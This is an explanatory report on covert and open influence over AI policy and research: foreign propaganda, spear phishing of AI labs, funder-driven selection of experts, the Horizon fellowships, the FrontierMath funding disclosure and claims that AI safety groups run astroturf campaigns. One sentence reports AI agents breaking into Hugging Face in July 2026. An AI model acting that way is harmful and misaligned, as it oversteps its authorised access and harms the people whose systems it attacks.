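Linvill told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much keener to promote China's own data centres than to attack American ones. This fits an earlier finding by Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online campaigns. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that performed well and was reportedly very cheap to build, and Graphika found Chinese state accounts and their supporters celebrating it as a threat to American dominance in AI.

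The accounts, which included those of diplomats, embassies and state media, posted on X, Facebook, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). Most of this was open propaganda rather than an influence operation, although some of the unofficial accounts may have concealed state ties. The posts came days before American technology shares fell sharply, but Graphika did not show that they contributed to the fall. Investors had good reason to worry about a cheap and capable competitor regardless of the posts.

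### The International Burke Institute

A Russian operation put much more effort into looking credible. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators wrote in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove any sign of the language from their English posts.

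The institute's website claimed that famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, were among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name. For example, the site credited a paper on migration to a professor of food chemistry and used her photograph. The site also carried the institute's own "sovereignty index", which was favourable to Russia and disparaging of Western countries. A reader who recognised the scholars' names or checked that the articles were real might have trusted the index as well.

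In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the institute's list included at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works. None had heard of the institute. She also reports that Meta, which removed related accounts, found attempts to post fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine research-hosting sites. The institute published an angry, unsigned statement disputing press coverage of the findings, but did not explain why its website listed UNICEF as a partner when UNICEF denied being one.

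OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three because it had reached some genuine users on several platforms. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It is less certain who controlled the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

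The institute's subjects were mostly Ukraine, European politics and national sovereignty, and neither OpenAI nor Brandt mentions AI policy among them. The same method could still work in AI policy, where much of the research circulates as think-tank reports and papers that no journal has reviewed. New institutes also appear often enough in the field that an unfamiliar name wouldn't seem odd.

### AI safety researchers as targets

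None of these operations was aimed at AI safety researchers. The Chinese posts were written for the general public, and the data centre campaign was about electricity bills. The campaign's operators apparently had no interest in whether advanced AI might be dangerous.

Foreign spies target people who work on AI mainly to steal from them. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that somebody had sent emails to fewer than ten people, most or all of them apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The emails asked for help with an AI tool and had an attachment containing software that would have let the sender control the recipient's computer. This is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person. Later that year OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group had tried the same technique on its employees by posing as a ChatGPT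 user with a technical problem.

Although the sender in such a case lies about who he is, as the operator of a sock puppet does, this is espionage, because he wants access to a computer and doesn't care what its owner thinks about AI. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials worried about espionage told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal AI technology.

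Espionage can become an influence operation if the spies publish what they steal, as Russian military intelligence did with the Democratic Party's emails in 2016. A safety researcher's private messages about a colleague, a donor or a bill could be embarrassing enough to use in the same way. States have also approached individuals directly to influence debate. Nimmo mentions an Iranian operation whose invented journalists asked real people for interviews, much as "Michael Chen" later did for Acutus.

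An operation against AI safety researchers might also be hard to notice. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, and X can see how accounts on its platform behave, but a small forum is unlikely to have a team that looks for foreign operators. The Breakout Scale, the usual measure of an operation's success, would not be much help either. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for operations that don't need a large audience. The paper cites a commercial campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, after which Anthropic called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities. An operator who spent a year winning the trust of forty researchers on a single forum would be in Category One, the same category as an operation whose posts nobody saw.

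## How funders shape research and policy advice

A funder can shift expert opinion openly, while an operator with a false persona would need patience and luck to win over dozens of researchers. Suppose ten researchers study whether a product is dangerous, and three of them sincerely think it is safe. The manufacturer gives grants to those three and ignores the other seven. Ten years later, the three run large laboratories, their former students hold good jobs, and a legislator who wants expert advice will probably talk to one of them. Experts as a group now seem much less worried, even though none of them lied or changed their mind.

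*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". In one of its examples, drug companies promoted only the scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective.

People who complain that a funder has bought a field's opinions may mean that it chose people who already agreed with it, that its money changed what they said, or that it told them what to say. These accusations need different evidence. An investigator could show selection by comparing what successful applicants published before their first grant with what rejected applicants published, although usually only the funder knows who was rejected. To show that money changed what people said, the investigator would have to compare recipients' statements before and after a grant with those of similar people who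 got none, since many people who work on AI have revised their views in recent years anyway. Dictation is the most serious accusation but the easiest to prove, because instructions leave a record in emails, contracts and edited drafts.

### Questions, access, careers and silence

Funders also influence a field through the questions they pay for. Coca-Cola has funded a lot of research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. The research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. Social media companies have supported studies of why users share false stories, while giving outsiders little chance to study the platforms' algorithms. Comparing the topics of funded and unfunded work would reveal such a skew, but it wouldn't show who caused it, because researchers who already like a topic may seek out the funder that pays for it.

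Some research requires a company's data or models, so the company can choose who studies it. When Meta worked with academics to study its effect on the 2020 American election, the two lead academics already had ties to the company, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Outside researchers who test unreleased AI models depend on the developers in the same way. The best evidence of whether developers use this control to shape research would be the access agreements, a list of researchers who were refused access, and a record of whether anyone lost access after publishing something critical.

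Career prospects have a slower effect. A young researcher who hopes to work at an AI company, or to get a grant from the field's largest donor, has a reason not to offend that organisation. If researchers tended to soften their criticism of an organisation in the year before it hired or funded them, that would be fairly good evidence of this effect, though some might have come to like the organisation.

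Self-censorship by grant recipients is the hardest effect of funding to detect, because the criticism is never written. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other faculties could infer, without being threatened, that they might lose funding if they acted against a donor's interests. An anonymous survey could show whether grant recipients criticise a donor more freely in private, and an investigator could check whether organisations become more critical of a donor after its grant ends.

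### Big Tech and Big Tobacco

The Toronto example comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. After the link between smoking and lung cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The lawyers who controlled much of the funding rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and sought out projects that blamed lung cancer on other things, such as keeping pet birds.

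Abdalla and Abdalla identified four aims behind this spending: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence what scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics who could speak for the industry. They looked for signs that technology companies' money could serve the same aims. Their main evidence was a count of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley who had received money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. A broader count also included professors who had worked for one of the companies or held a fellowship from one as a student.

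| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% is the kind of figure quoted most often, but it is the least informative because even an old internship counts as a financial tie. The percentages also leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. The 52% would fall to 29% if none of those professors had received direct funding, and rise to 73% if all of them had. The ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have had direct funding, so these figures don't suggest that companies singled them out.

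The counts show how much opportunity companies had to influence academics, but not how much they used it. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, because nobody has forced technology companies to open their files, as litigation forced tobacco companies to. They do cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were Google's own employees. They also admit they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, which attracts attention but doesn't help readers judge how alike the two industries are.

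Newer studies cover more people and examine the possible effects of funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through a job, a grant or joint work. A tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

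Only 21% of the authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. Selection by companies would produce this pattern, but companies could also be returning to the same people because they are good. Industry ties also seem to be related to which questions get studied. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is weaker because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let journals print their names.

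These papers were about social media, but some of the same patterns appear in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by Big Tech were also more insular than other papers. Disclosures have also been missing in AI policy. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent proposal for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had company affiliations that the proposal didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

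### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews about regulatory capture in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly to researchers and think-tank staff, but also to one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

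The table separated direct influence on officials from influence through academics, the media, private auditors and public opinion. Interviewees most often chose agenda-setting (15 interviews), which includes persuading officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Next came lobbying and other advocacy (13), influence through academia (10) and control of information (9). The high social or technical status of industry figures and influence through the media each came up in seven interviews. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important. The interviews took place before AI donors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

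These numbers show only what a small group of experts noticed when given a list, so they can't show how well any method works. The interviews give more useful detail. The former congressional staffer described a form of selection, saying companies can support people with sincere beliefs "that happen to line up with theirs". An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large share had.

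Most interviewees didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that rules would be too weak, whereas in the classic theory of capture, big companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) was much more pessimistic, calling AI companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. The two works used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse things became.

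Wei and colleagues deliberately limited their study to influence by companies. Gifts from supporters of RAND, a policy research institute, paid for the study, and RAND has also hosted fellows from a programme that AI safety donors fund. There is no sign that a donor chose the study's scope, but someone who read only this study would learn nothing about the influence of philanthropic money in the same field.

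### One donor's share of AI safety

People in the field estimate that in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety, Longview Philanthropy about $60 million, and Macroscopic about $30 million. By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 82% of the three funders' total. Its share of all AI safety funding was probably a little lower, because the total leaves out other donors and may count some grants twice when one funder's money passes through another.

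An individual organisation can depend on Coefficient Giving even more. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its website. Those from Coefficient total about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient's share is about 96%. These figures exclude Epoch's contracts with companies and governments.

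Such dependence gives a funder power even if the funder doesn't want it. If Coefficient lost interest in a question, much of the research on it might stop, and an organisation that wanted to criticise Coefficient would have to consider who else could pay its staff. But dependence doesn't show that anyone has changed their conclusions. Epoch says it takes no position on whether AI progress is good, doesn't lobby, and looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. Its staff also disagree with one another about AI, which would be unlikely if its main donor had hired it to spread a message.

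The field's funding is becoming less concentrated. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, and it links its new name to its growing number of donors. Forecasts for AI safety funding in 2026 were $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview, $100 million from Macroscopic and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had given nothing the year before. That would reduce Coefficient's share of the four funders' total to about 59%.

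The new money, however, comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit arm of a company that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and some of that will probably go to groups that judge Anthropic. If several donors with AI fortunes replaced the field's one dominant donor, the field would depend less on one couple but more on the industry.

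### The Horizon fellowships

The best-known accusation against this philanthropic network appeared in Politico in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised where they worked. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers; his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

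By then, the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries. The Chronicle also notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Companies have used fellowships too. Wei and colleagues cite a later Politico report that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI.

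Critics feared the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes rather than on rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation whose founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the network.

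In the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon answered similar criticism by saying that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. By then it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in letting "AI" insert staffers who might write AI laws. His concern about privately funded staff is reasonable, but he equated Horizon's donors with the AI industry.

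Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was acting "covertly" is hard to defend. Open Philanthropy's grants database has a page for the fellowship's 2022 class, with an award date of January 2022 and a total of $2,869,940. The page lists all 15 fellows and their hosts, including Heinrich's office and a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The award date doesn't prove when the page went online, and the page doesn't cover later fellows. A lobbyist or voter who met a fellow also might not have known who was paying them. Still, Open Philanthropy disclosed much more than Build American AI's donors did.

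Selection is the most plausible of the three accusations, even if nobody screened applicants for ideology. The donors chose to pay for expertise in AI and biotechnology, and people who already worry about those subjects are more likely to apply. An office that gets an AI specialist at no charge will probably spend more time on AI. The effect can outlast the fellowship. All the fellows who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors.

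There is much less evidence that the money changed fellows' views, and none in the published accounts that a donor dictated their work. The Washington Examiner points out that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped. Many Republicans wanted to restrict chip sales to China anyway, so the bill is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. David Sacks and other critics have since used funding ties like these to make a much broader accusation.

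The fear that the fellows would serve AI companies now looks less plausible for OpenAI, whose president was by 2026 a major donor to a campaign against many of the rules that AI safety groups wanted. Anthropic fits the critics' case better, because it supports some of those rules and has several ties to the fellows' funders.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI failed to disclose an important funder in 2024. That November it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The paper's four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

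In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding and reported that many contributors hadn't known about it. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The details came out in a reply by Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu and then in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions.

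Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and it hadn't named the company. Its contract barred it from publicly revealing OpenAI's role without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but didn't get it until shortly before the launch of o3. However, Epoch conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

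Contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to email problems or work on them in common online tools, so they reasonably assumed that AI developers had no access to the problems. Some people on LessWrong were angry for another reason. They thought contributors had meant to help the world notice dangerous progress in AI, and had instead given one developer a tool for speeding it up.

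Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Such a promise would still let a developer gain an advantage by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the designs that did best. The safeguard against this was a set of problems that OpenAI couldn't study in the same way. Besiroglu said OpenAI hadn't seen this set, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that his team was still developing it. The later clarification described 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

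A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large distortion. If a model could solve 25% of problems of this difficulty, its score on the set would vary by chance between about 13% and 37% in 19 cases out of 20. A gain of five percentage points from OpenAI's access could easily go unnoticed.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said he couldn't vouch for it before an independent test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, which had probably used more computing power. Later models have far surpassed both scores, so the dispute now matters mainly for what it shows about disclosure.

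OpenAI's contract with Epoch controlled what Epoch could say about OpenAI's sponsorship. This documented secrecy let OpenAI advertise a result on a test that looked entirely independent, and it was enough to mislead people who were deciding whether to contribute or how far to trust the score. OpenAI does not appear to have told Epoch what to conclude.

Epoch AI apologised and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. Its funding page now lists OpenAI's payment for the FrontierMath benchmark, two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch gives amounts for its large donations but not for these contracts, so readers can't tell how much it relies on OpenAI's money.

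## The charge that AI safety is itself a covert campaign

Some critics of the AI safety movement see its funding as evidence of a plan. In the strongest version of their charge, a few very rich people came to believe AI might destroy humanity, a possibility most voters had never considered. These donors paid for research groups to study the danger, fellowships to bring it into congressional offices, a journalism programme to report on it and, most recently, populist groups to march against it. The critics say a legislator now hears the same warning from a scientist, an aide, a reporter and an angry constituent, without realising that the same donors funded all four. They conclude that the donors manufactured the public's concern and will get laws they could never have won by arguing openly.

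### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in a post on X that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His evidence was a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is a poor argument, because the figures were similar in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where nobody suggests that American donors manufactured public opinion.

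Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict rules on advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX). By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

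She is largely right about the research groups. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, whether organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy. Berger said this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. But the source of its funding doesn't show whether research is good. When AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack, even though OpenAI's own president had donated to the other side.

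Weiss-Blatt's description fits the public less well. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers that preoccupy the billionaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar finding from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. The public ranked extinction lowest among its possible concerns about AI, although the foundation had reason to hope for a different result. If the donors wanted the public to share their fear, they had mostly failed by April 2026.

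Even so, the charge has powerful supporters. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told the *New York Post* about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, an article on the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticised the newspaper for not telling readers who funds Leamer's group. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Johnston, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

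### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The largest figures come from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The summary of the group's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruist donors and people behind Anthropic that has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

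| Part of the total | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9 billion | Grants for all causes, including global health and farm animals |
| Political donations | $611 million | Donations from the whole network, 99.8% of them to Democrats |
| Other spending | About $1.4 billion, if the $5.9 billion includes the political donations | No breakdown in the summary |
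| Pledges | $37.8 billion | Future gifts by Anthropic's co-founders |

About 86% of the total is therefore money that nobody has given yet. The amount matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which counted $5.4 billion for each of seven co-founders, or 80% of each one's estimated stake when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. The real sum will depend on the company's value when they sell and on whether they keep their promises. They have not promised to spend it on AI, and Transformer expects that much of Anthropic staff's wealth could go to causes such as malaria treatment and bed nets.

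The AI share of the money already spent is harder to work out. Longterm Wiki's *Giving Pledge* gives the lowest figure, about $336 million of Moskovitz's giving for AI safety. That would be 9% of Coefficient's $3.9 billion, but the wiki is an unreliable source whose own percentages don't quite add up. In 2025, Coefficient gave about $400 million for AI safety, out of a little over $1 billion for all causes. If it had always spent 40% on AI, the total would be about $1.6 billion. This is a high estimate, and the true figure is probably well below it, since AI safety was a smaller field in earlier years.

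Weiss-Blatt's total for all donors is a useful check, because she has no reason to undercount. Her $1 billion is about a sixth of the $5.9 billion that the Bull Moose Project attributes to the "machine". Even if she missed half of the spending, two-thirds of that $5.9 billion would have gone to something other than AI risk.

The figures also became more alarming as people repeated them. In the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti wrote that the network had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That can't be right, because the total includes money for vaccines and bed nets. The *Post* then presented the total as evidence that "doomers" had been spending a fortune, although one donor on the Bull Moose Project's list, Reid Hoffman, was an early backer of OpenAI and is a well-known optimist about AI.

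The criticism of Moskovitz's political donations is fairer. The Bull Moose Project says he gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, and a Republican legislator could reasonably keep that in mind when an organisation he funds asks for a meeting. But donations to candidates and parties appear in public filings, so they are evidence of partisanship rather than of a covert campaign.

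### Reporters, evaluators and state laws

Critics' best argument about the press concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for fellows to work in newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points to an NBC story by a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid. Tarbell is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject the fellow was covering. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a broader accusation about groups that warn of AI's harms.

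Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and it doesn't choose fellows for their ideology. It also refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. A fellow might still hesitate to criticise the people who pay for the job, but NBC had told its readers about Tarbell and the institute, the kind of disclosure that Build American AI's influencer videos lacked. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, and Transformer discloses this in its articles about Coefficient and Anthropic.

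The Foundation for Freedom Online focuses on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that some people want to embed inside AI companies. It calls METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on METR's tests. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Transformer makes a better criticism when it says that many independent evaluators share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, a problem that refusing donations can't fix.

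Another accusation is that Republican states are adopting left-wing AI laws without knowing it. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found that several of Encode's staff had worked for Democratic lawmakers or left-leaning groups. It also reported that Encode had deleted a blog post critical of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which suggests that Encode wanted to look less left-wing to Republicans. But this is ordinary advocacy. Encode lobbies under its own name, and legislators can look up its staff. It says it works with both parties, and it has promoted the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg.

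### Humans First

The most serious example is Humans First, which organises protests against AI companies and data centres. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a fake grassroots movement. The article says Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group without advertising that they worked for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient.

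The main facts are correct. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that Zhang, the managing director of CAIS, and Agarwal, a project associate there, incorporated what became Humans First in California in January 2026. CAIS also "incubated" the group and lent it startup money. Transformer shares a funder with CAIS, so it had little reason to invent a connection that embarrasses both.

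It is less clear how far anyone hid the sponsorship of Humans First. In March 2026, weeks after the group launched, Spitfire News attended its town hall in New York and asked where the money came from. An organiser answered that CAIS had incubated the group, which a group determined to conceal its sponsor wouldn't have said. But Humans First described itself as grassroots, and The Dossier says that its website didn't name the people who had incorporated it. California's corporate records did name them, but that is no better a defence than OpenAI's state filing was for its child-safety coalition.

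Humans First's finances are still partly secret. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who became the group's chair in April, told Transformer that it hadn't repaid the loan, and declined to say how large the loan was. The group did not answer when Transformer asked about other funders. Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the January 6 riot, rejected the idea that effective altruists controlled her. "I am not for sale," she said, adding that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier and that some of her team probably still hadn't. Her account makes it unlikely that she is knowingly fronting for the movement, and suggests that people were working for Humans First without knowing much about where it came from.

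A front group normally does what its sponsor wants, but Humans First has changed a lot since CAIS set it up. It began as a nonpartisan organisation with left and right wings. In April it became purely conservative, and Joe Allen, who had helped start it, left because of the split. It also asked politicians to refuse money from eleven "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, which would be an odd demand from an Anthropic front. CAIS could have some leverage until the loan is repaid, but its continued control of the group is only alleged.

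*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that some people sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. Political groups and companies routinely test messages, but the practice becomes deceptive when the message hides what the organisation wants. At the New York town hall, organisers openly said that AI might kill everyone. By the summer, Humans First was organising protests against data centres. More than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain at one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local residents had already been fighting the data centre, so nobody manufactured their anger. But they may not have known that the group co-hosting their protest had come out of an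 organisation concerned with much larger dangers.

One of the Dossier's weaker claims is that Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, became a co-founder "in collaboration with the Future of Life Institute". Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, invited political and civic leaders to a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, which paraphrases earlier reporting by The Verge, says Allen confirmed that he was among them. That invitation did not make him a co-founder of a different group, and Allen told Transformer that his talks with CAIS had begun the previous summer.

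The New Orleans meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories included Bannon, Glenn Beck and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) announced the declaration under the institute's own name, and signatories almost certainly knew who was organising it. Critics can fairly complain, however, that the list of attendees is private.

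The Dossier also calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle". Sacks called it "a censorship power play" half an hour into the New York meeting, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The Florida bill the group supported would have required a parent's permission for a child to have an account with a chatbot companion. Spitfire News raises a reasonable concern that such laws force adults to hand over identity documents, but this privacy objection doesn't show that anyone planned to censor conservatives.

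The Dossier is Jordan Schachtel's newsletter, so he almost certainly wrote or approved the article. He is also the adviser at the Sacks-linked group Innovation Council Action whose articles Urban Legend's campaigns promoted. Model Republic did not establish that the campaigns promoted the article about Humans First. Other attacks came from people with similar interests. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien attacked the group for using a "leftist network" to set up its protests. The accusers' interests don't affect the accuracy of the incorporation records, but they are a reason to check their other claims.

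### Foreign agents

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made a different version of the charge in 2024, claiming that the hidden influence was European. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says that he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Under the Act, anyone who does political work in the United States at the direction of a foreign government, company or other organisation must register and disclose the work.

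In a letter of 21 November, Cruz alleged that the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered, according to *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The Centre, a British nonprofit, had co-hosted a policy conference in San Francisco, lobbied federal officials and submitted comments on American AI policy. Whether the Act applied would have depended on who was directing the work and on any exemptions. The Centre had done all of this under its own name, however, and the conference and public comments were not covert. It had also received grants from Open Philanthropy, an American donor, so some of the alleged European influence had American funding.

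Cruz gave even weaker examples, including an AI agreement the United States had signed with Britain. Governments announce such agreements, and the Biden administration had chosen to sign this one.

The Centre said it was aware of the request. No charge against it has become public. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, which made a case against a think tank even less likely.

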